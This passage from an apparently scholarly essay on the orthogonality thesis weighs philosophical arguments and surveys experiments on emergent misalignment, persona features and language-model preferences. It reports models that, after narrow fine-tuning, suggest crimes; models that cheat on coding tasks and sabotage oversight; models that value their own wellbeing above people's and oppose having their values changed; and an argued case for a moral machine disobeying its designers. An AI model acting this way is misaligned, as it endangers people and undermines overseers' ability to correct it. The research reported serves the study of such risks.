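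Müller and Cannon said that the idea of moral insight without moral motivation needed a substantial defence, and Dung supplies much of one. If externalism is true, a machine can have moral insight without being motivated by it. Even if strong internalism is true, an unmotivated machine need lack only what internalists would call moral judgement.

Lu's *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) draws a related distinction in setting out three requirements for a machine to have ethics of its own. The machine must be capable of moral reasoning, which includes working out for itself what principles to follow. It must also intend to follow those principles, and be able to criticise and revise them. Because intention is a separate requirement, this account allows for a machine that reasons about morality without intending to be moral.

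### Whether such a machine would be a superintelligence

A critic can turn Dung's account of the amoralist against him:

1. A superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.
2. Morality is a domain of interest, and people have some moral knowledge.
3. If strong internalism is true, an agent with no moral motivation makes no genuine moral judgements, and so has no moral knowledge.
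4. So a machine with no moral motivation does worse than people in a domain of interest, and is not a superintelligence.

This rejoinder is powerful because it relies only on the standard definition of superintelligence and the internalism that Dung grants. Häggström also agreed that a machine bad at ethical reasoning wouldn't count as superintelligent. The word "virtually" in that definition allows some exceptions, but morality would be a large one, since people draw on it in law, politics, friendship and raising children.

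Dung doesn't discuss this rejoinder in the article. The following reply is a reconstruction from other things he says there.

He would probably answer first that the machine doesn't lack any cognitive ability. He says that amoralists fail to make genuine moral judgements because their judgements lack the right connection to motivation, and that this failure is independent of their intelligence. Bostrom's definition is about cognitive performance, and by that measure the machine does better than people, since it gives better answers to moral questions and better reasons for them. Similarly, if a machine wrote a perfect letter of apology without being sorry, we might refuse to call the letter a real apology, but we wouldn't conclude that the machine was bad at writing letters.

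He could also concede that a machine must make sincere moral judgements to count as a superintelligence. Early in the article he notes that an AI might be able to overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, if it were better than people in some strategically important domains. A machine that surpassed everyone at science, planning and persuasion but made no sincere moral judgements would be such an AI. The critic's definition makes every superintelligence moral only by excluding machines like this one, which would be just as dangerous under another name.

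This seems a good answer to anyone who hopes superintelligence will be safe by definition. It also protects the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom meant it, since he was talking about instrumental intelligence.

But the critic might say that a machine without moral motivation would also be worse at other things, such as predicting how people react to an insult or a broken promise, because it had never cared about either. A colour-blind fruit packer with an instrument that measures wavelengths can sort ripe apples from unripe ones better than his colleagues. A machine might similarly predict moral reactions without sharing them. Whether it could do so in every case depends on how minds learn, which nobody can find out by studying the meaning of "moral judgement".

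### Morality from consistency

In the argument so far, morality is a set of facts that a machine would have to discover and then care about. Kant's followers try to avoid both steps by arguing that any agent that acts for reasons is already committed to morality, and that an immoral agent contradicts itself.

Christine Korsgaard is the best-known recent defender of this approach. In outline, she argues like this:

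1. A creature that can reflect on its impulses can't simply act on them. It needs a reason to act on one and not another.
2. It finds its reasons in ways of thinking about itself that it values, such as being a mother or a citizen.
3. Those roles can give it reasons only if it values being the kind of creature that needs reasons at all. Korsgaard calls this valuing its own humanity.
4. Reasons are not private. If my humanity gives you a reason to consider me, yours gives me a reason to consider you.
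5. So anyone who acts for reasons must value the humanity of everyone else.

If this works, it applies to reflective machines too, however little they resemble people.

Armstrong mentions that A. Kornai had already used Alan Gewirth's version of the idea in 2013 as a starting point for thinking about the morality of machines. Gewirth argued that every agent must respect all other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. His argument is roughly that whatever I am trying to do, I need freedom and well-being to do it, so I must claim a right to them. The only ground for my claim is that I am an agent with purposes. Other agents have purposes too, so I must grant them the same right.

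Both arguments are most doubtful where they move from what one agent needs or values to what it owes others. A chess player needs her queen, but she doesn't have to believe that her opponent ought to leave it alone, and she can try to take her opponent's queen without contradicting herself. A paperclip maximizer could likewise need and defend its factories without claiming that anyone does wrong by attacking them. Gewirth's argument requires the machine to claim a right, and Korsgaard's requires it to treat reasons as something agents share.

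It is also unclear why a machine would correct the contradiction if there were one. Omohundro's traveller has a practical reason to sort out her preferences, because driving in circles wastes fuel. A machine that values its own agency and ignores everybody else's doesn't make fewer paperclips as a result. It would need to care about consistency for its own sake, or have a design that ruled out such an inconsistency.

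The most famous objection to Korsgaard is Allan Gibbard's coherent Caligula, whom Petersen also had to allow for. This Caligula has no false beliefs, and his plans for maximising suffering are perfectly consistent, so consistency alone doesn't seem to rule him out.

The usual complaint against selfish people, that they make an exception of themselves, doesn't apply to Caligula or to a pure paperclip maximizer. Caligula would be delighted if everyone behaved as he does, since there would be more suffering, so asking him to imagine it doesn't help. He even has a reason to welcome his own torture if it would add to the total. The paperclip maximizer is just as impartial, and would have its own casing melted down for clips once it had no other useful work left.

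Korsgaard's defenders can answer that Caligula's attitudes may contain a contradiction that would emerge if we described them fully. Similarly, someone can picture a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, although there is no such number. Caligula's plans depend on his own power to choose and reason, for instance, so he may have to value that power. But he can value it as a tool for causing pain, and see no reason to value it in his victims unless they too would use it to cause pain.

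Caligula doesn't prove that the Kantian approach fails, because his position might contain a hidden contradiction. But anyone who used that approach as a reason to trust a superintelligence would have to find the contradiction and show that the machine would care about it. Kantians could also say that something that never asks for reasons isn't an agent in their sense. Their argument might then not apply to a paperclip maximizer, which would still control its factories.

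### What a moral machine might do to people

Even a machine certain to do what is right might not be safe for humans. Müller and Cannon allowed that morality might favour human extinction. They added that someone could accept this and regret it as a human being, but that those who warn about AI don't take that position.

Häggström replied that Bostrom had come very close to that position in his 2014 book. Bostrom considered what would follow if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that leads to the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligence that followed this theory would try to turn as much matter as possible into what Bostrom called "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are poorly designed for that purpose, so the superintelligence would replace us.

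Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way, where they could live for billions of years, and the machine uses almost everything else it can reach to produce pleasure. The machine would still have about a hundred billion galaxies, so leaving one to people would reduce the pleasure it could produce by about one part in a hundred billion.

Häggström's discussion shows that this offer depends on the Tall Order being false. If designers can give a machine whatever values they choose, they can build in the exception. But if any superintelligence must follow the true morality, and that morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the machine won't sacrifice pleasure in even one galaxy for our sake, however small a fraction of the total that would be.

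A moral machine could also cause problems for people under less extreme theories. Sekatskaya argues that a genuine moral agent would have a duty to disobey its designers whenever their instructions conflicted with the moral truth. She thinks the first conflict might concern the machine itself, since it would reject any list of values that treated it as a mere tool. Its designers might think it had malfunctioned, and if they were wrong about morality, they could not easily find out.

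Dung remarks that if our extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. People who want to know whether they and their children will survive may find little comfort in that. For them, the question is how likely the true morality is to spare us compared with whatever goal the machine would otherwise have. Given that someone builds a superintelligence, let *t* be the probability of the Tall Order, *e* the probability that the true morality calls for our removal, and *h* the probability that a machine would destroy us if the Tall Order were false. Then:

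Risk of extinction = *t* × *e* + (1 − *t*) × *h*

Häggström says the possibility of the Tall Order lowers the risk from AI, though not to zero. If *t* is 20%, *e* is 2% and *h* is 10%, the risk falls from 10% to 8.4%. But the risk stays at 10% if *e* is also 10%, and rises to 14% if *e* is 30%. So someone who thinks hedonistic utilitarianism may well be true could reasonably hope that superintelligent machines will not be compelled to act on it.

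## Whether training ties abilities to particular goals

Even if any ability can in principle go with any goal, the methods people use to build capable machines might produce some combinations far more often than others. For example, a machine that learns about the world from people might pick up some of their values. Philosophers have proposed hypotheses about this, and researchers have recently run relevant experiments. Most of the experiments use language models, the programs behind chatbots, which get much of their ability by learning to predict human writing.

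### Railton's root connection

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) suggests that there may be a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as who might get hurt. If both abilities come from the same learning, removing one would seriously damage the other. He contrasts this with ethics that engineers add to a finished intelligence, which they could presumably remove without making the machine any less clever.

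Some of Railton's evidence comes from research on psychopaths, which finds serious deficits in their attention, impulse control and ability to foresee bad outcomes, for themselves as well as for others. These findings conflict with the way people often imagine psychopaths, as cold and calculating. Railton thinks the deficits help explain why psychopaths find it hard to stick to long-term plans.

He also draws on child development. Infants learn to predict people by working out what they want and believe, and the same understanding helps infants get on with others. Toddlers try to help strangers finish tasks without being promised a reward, and children of three or four resist rules they consider harmful or unfair. In brain imaging studies, ethical judgement relies heavily on a network that people also use to remember, imagine possible futures and infer what others are thinking.

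All this evidence is about humans, and abilities can fail together without depending on each other. A stroke often takes away both speech and the use of the right arm because the brain areas involved are close together, even though speech doesn't depend on the arm. Whatever causes psychopathy might similarly damage foresight and concern for others separately.

Railton acknowledges that "Machiavellian" people can be quite intelligent and do well for years by taking advantage of others. He answers that exploiting a community of knowledge is different from building one, and that self-driving cars would learn faster if they shared their data than if each used it for its own advantage. But a thousand copies of a paperclip maximizer could share everything they learned, because they would all have the same goal, and they would have no reason to treat people as members of the group. A machine could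 also learn from the writings of cooperative people without being cooperative itself.

Railton's hypothesis is about what will happen by default. As Dung notes, Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so his hypothesis and Bostrom's claim about possible agents could both be true.

### Skill at almost any reward

Dung argues that opponents of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that a machine needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He doubts that such goals are needed because of reinforcement learning, in which engineers specify a reward and a system learns to collect as much of it as possible. Engineers can use almost any reward, and the system can become excellent at earning it. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle forever, collecting points, instead of playing the game as intended.

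He treats the reward function as the system's final goal, using "goal" in a modest sense, as a way of describing patterns in behaviour. Even in that sense, the goal a system learns can differ from its reward function. Suppose engineers reward a robot for picking ripe tomatoes in a greenhouse where everything red is a ripe tomato. The robot may learn to pick anything red, and nobody will notice until it picks up something else, such as a red glove.

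Dung admits several limits to the argument. One is that the reward must not be too sparse. If a machine gets a reward only for completing a paperclip factory, which takes 20 correct steps, and it has a one in ten chance of getting each step right by luck, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts and so almost never get a reward to learn from. Its designers would have to train it on something else first, perhaps copying human engineers, and it might keep some of what it learned there.

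He also says that the argument may not carry over to other training methods. It is harder to say what final goal a system trained by those methods would have, and some philosophers deny that a system trained purely on labelled examples can have goals at all. Most importantly, although a wide variety of rewards can produce skill at video games, Dung leaves open whether an equally wide variety could produce the ability to solve many complex real-world problems. If not, that ability would constrain a machine's goals to some extent, much as Railton suspects.

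Language models are a hard case for both of them. Dung counts these models as products of reinforcement learning because companies use human ratings to train them after they have learned to predict text. But by then the models already have a great deal of general ability, so the reinforcement learning mostly redirects what they gained from learning to predict text.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

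In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They generated 6,000 questions on each subject, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer. They then tested the copies on 44 other prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice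 suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct advice didn't become misaligned.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. The training signal was only a score for each answer, which contains much less information than a set of written examples. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

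They looked for that representation using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, which they called the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where persona features come from. In four publicly downloadable models, strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with the features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

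These experiments give Railton some support, since they show that apparently separate lessons can be connected. A model that learns to give harmful advice about brakes may also start giving harmful answers on other subjects. But Railton's hypothesis also implies that such a model should become worse at solving problems. Wang and colleagues selected versions of o3-mini that gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time, so the misaligned models could still write clearly. Coherence is a low standard for intelligence, so his hypothesis remains largely untested.

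The results are mixed for Dung's view. As he would expect, the same model could become helpful or malicious depending on what people rewarded. But rewarding bad advice on one subject taught the model much more than to give that advice. The text it was trained on earlier apparently helped determine what sort of agent the reward produced.

Something loosely like Petersen's coherence reasoning may have happened here. Petersen had come to favour an approach based on finding short descriptions, and "act like a villain" is a shorter description of 6,000 pieces of bad advice than "give bad advice about cars but otherwise behave well". If this speculative explanation is right, the search for a simple, coherent interpretation made the model behave worse.

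Emergent misalignment also has limits. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on human-written data became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. In models trained on insecure code, 200 harmless training examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely. The main tests also measured what models wrote in reply to a question, which is weak evidence of whether they would pursue a harmful goal over weeks.

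Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from fine-tuning varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity beforehand could help predict where it would occur. They also varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task just as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Such a model is surely possible, but this kind of training doesn't seem to produce it easily.

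### What larger models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have anything like a utility function. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeated each comparison with the options in the opposite order, then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices:

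P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here P(*x* ≻ *y*) is the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y*, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of an outcome's utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If *x* and *y* have mean utilities of 1.0 and 0.4 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, the model should choose *x* about 73% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. They were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, like Omohundro's traveller. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' choices did so in fewer than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

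The preferences of more capable models were also more alike, and some were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But more capable models generally valued coercive power less. They were also more opposed to having their values changed, as the argument for goal-content integrity predicts, though Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

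Among these 23 models, ability and preferences did not vary independently. Bostrom's thesis is about possible agents, so this result doesn't refute it. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models have similar preferences because they learned from much of the same text.

The declining interest in coercion is consistent with Railton's view, but GPT-4o's valuation of lives is hard to reconcile with a growing sensitivity to ethics. That valuation also fits poorly with Petersen's view, because the larger models became more coherent without becoming impartial. It doesn't fit Dung's picture of a goal that engineers specify well either, since presumably nobody set out to reward a model for valuing Japanese lives more highly. But Mazeika and colleagues moved a model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, which also reduced political bias in new scenarios, so people can evidently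 change at least some of a model's preferences after it has acquired its abilities.

A model's answers to questions about its preferences may not predict what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the test on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for checking, but its subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap". *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated preferences from choices between actions with uncertain outcomes, and found that these estimates described models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) mentions other recent work in which models' actual choices were only moderately coherent.

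*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that larger models make more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks. On the hardest tasks, their errors are just as inconsistent or more so, though this trend is noisy. A model that fails unpredictably can still be dangerous, but it isn't much like a paperclip maximizer, which would pursue a single goal consistently.

There is also some direct evidence that language models entangle different kinds of value. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), models rated sentences for moral and economic value. The true economic values had almost no correlation with human moral ratings (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). But the models' economic ratings correlated with their moral ratings at 0.73 for one small open model and 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano. Railton hoped that ethical sensitivity would support other abilities, but here it seems to have made the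 models worse at judging economic value.

### Good answers about killer robots

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) claim in *SciFi-Benchmark* that their results challenge the orthogonality thesis. They had a language model recall decisions that robots and AIs make in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and generate alternatives. For the test, they used 51 questions from six works, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Three people labelled the possible decisions as desirable or undesirable, and the main results cover the 189 decisions on which all three agreed.

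Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, then judged the same decisions. In some runs it also had a "constitution", a list of rules to check each decision against. In others, the researchers told it to reverse its understanding of good and bad. The table shows how often it agreed with the human raters:

| Rules given to the model | Normal instructions | Good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
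| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 rules from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The decisions in the original stories agreed with the raters only 21.2% of the time. Sermanet and colleagues infer that an AI naturally gains common sense as it approaches general intelligence, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. They use the term "Paperclip Paradox" for the idea that an AI that trivially misunderstands its instructions may be powerful in a narrow field but probably not in general.

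This gets Bostrom's example wrong. His machine could know that its makers didn't want to become paperclips and still not care. The benchmark tests whether a model can recognise a good decision, so it can't show whether the model would be motivated to make one.

The second column of results fits the orthogonality thesis fairly well. A model that guessed would agree with the raters about half the time, but this one agreed only 23.3% of the time, so it must have recognised most of the good decisions and rejected them. Its answers, if reversed, would agree with the raters 76.7% of the time, almost as often as under normal instructions. The model seems to have kept nearly all its moral knowledge while using it for the opposite purpose. But it was following an instruction, so this doesn't show that it had acquired a bad final goal.

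Sermanet and colleagues also acknowledge that three raters are a small sample, that unanimous decisions are likely to be easy ones, and that the model already knew the stories. But the result makes one danger less likely. Bostrom raised the difficulty of defining happiness in code. Designers needn't do that if they can start with a model that understands the word about as well as most people do, though they still have to make the machine act on that understanding.

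### Values as a filter

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues that intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because an agent without values couldn't decide what to think about. He thinks of values as filters that pick out what is relevant. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would face 30⁶⁰ sequences (about 4 × 10⁸⁸), more than any computer could check, and the real world offers far more possibilities. Animals manage because evolution has given them shortcuts, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, which makes them spit out a poisonous berry without reasoning about it.

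He says that language models get their filters from human writing. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "wrong", because that is how people usually write. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models. He says a model asked to design a paperclip factory has zero probability of proposing human flesh as a raw material. Engineers could force a model to maximize a single quantity, he argues, but it would then have to work without its other filters and would face too many possibilities to handle.

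Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because AlphaZero plays it superbly without checking 10⁸⁸ sequences. It learned the filters it needed by practising with the single goal of winning. Heylighen can reply that chess has fixed rules and that AlphaZero could easily practise millions of games, whereas nobody can practise taking over the steel industry. That is a reasonable doubt about how far the method extends, and it is close to the question Dung left open.

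But even if an intelligent machine needs filters, they needn't be ethical, since a burglar and a locksmith notice the same things about a lock. Heylighen also thinks the texts models learn from are highly unlikely to include criminal plans, but Vetter and colleagues traced misaligned behaviour to stories about villains in such texts. A model that learns human values from human writing will also learn about cruelty, and the fine-tuning experiments show that little extra training may be needed to make it behave cruelly.

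Heylighen argues from uncomputable possibilities that a single-minded maximizer could never be highly intelligent in the real world, which would contradict even Bostrom's claim about what is possible. The argument works only against a machine that tries to examine every possibility, and Bostrom never said that a paperclip maximizer would have to do that. Heylighen's argument about language models is more persuasive, but it concerns what training on human text is likely to produce. A company that wanted a single-minded machine could start with a language model, keep its ability to judge what is relevant, and try to retrain its goal. Nobody has shown that such a goal would remain stable through years of complicated work, but Heylighen's argument doesn't rule it out.
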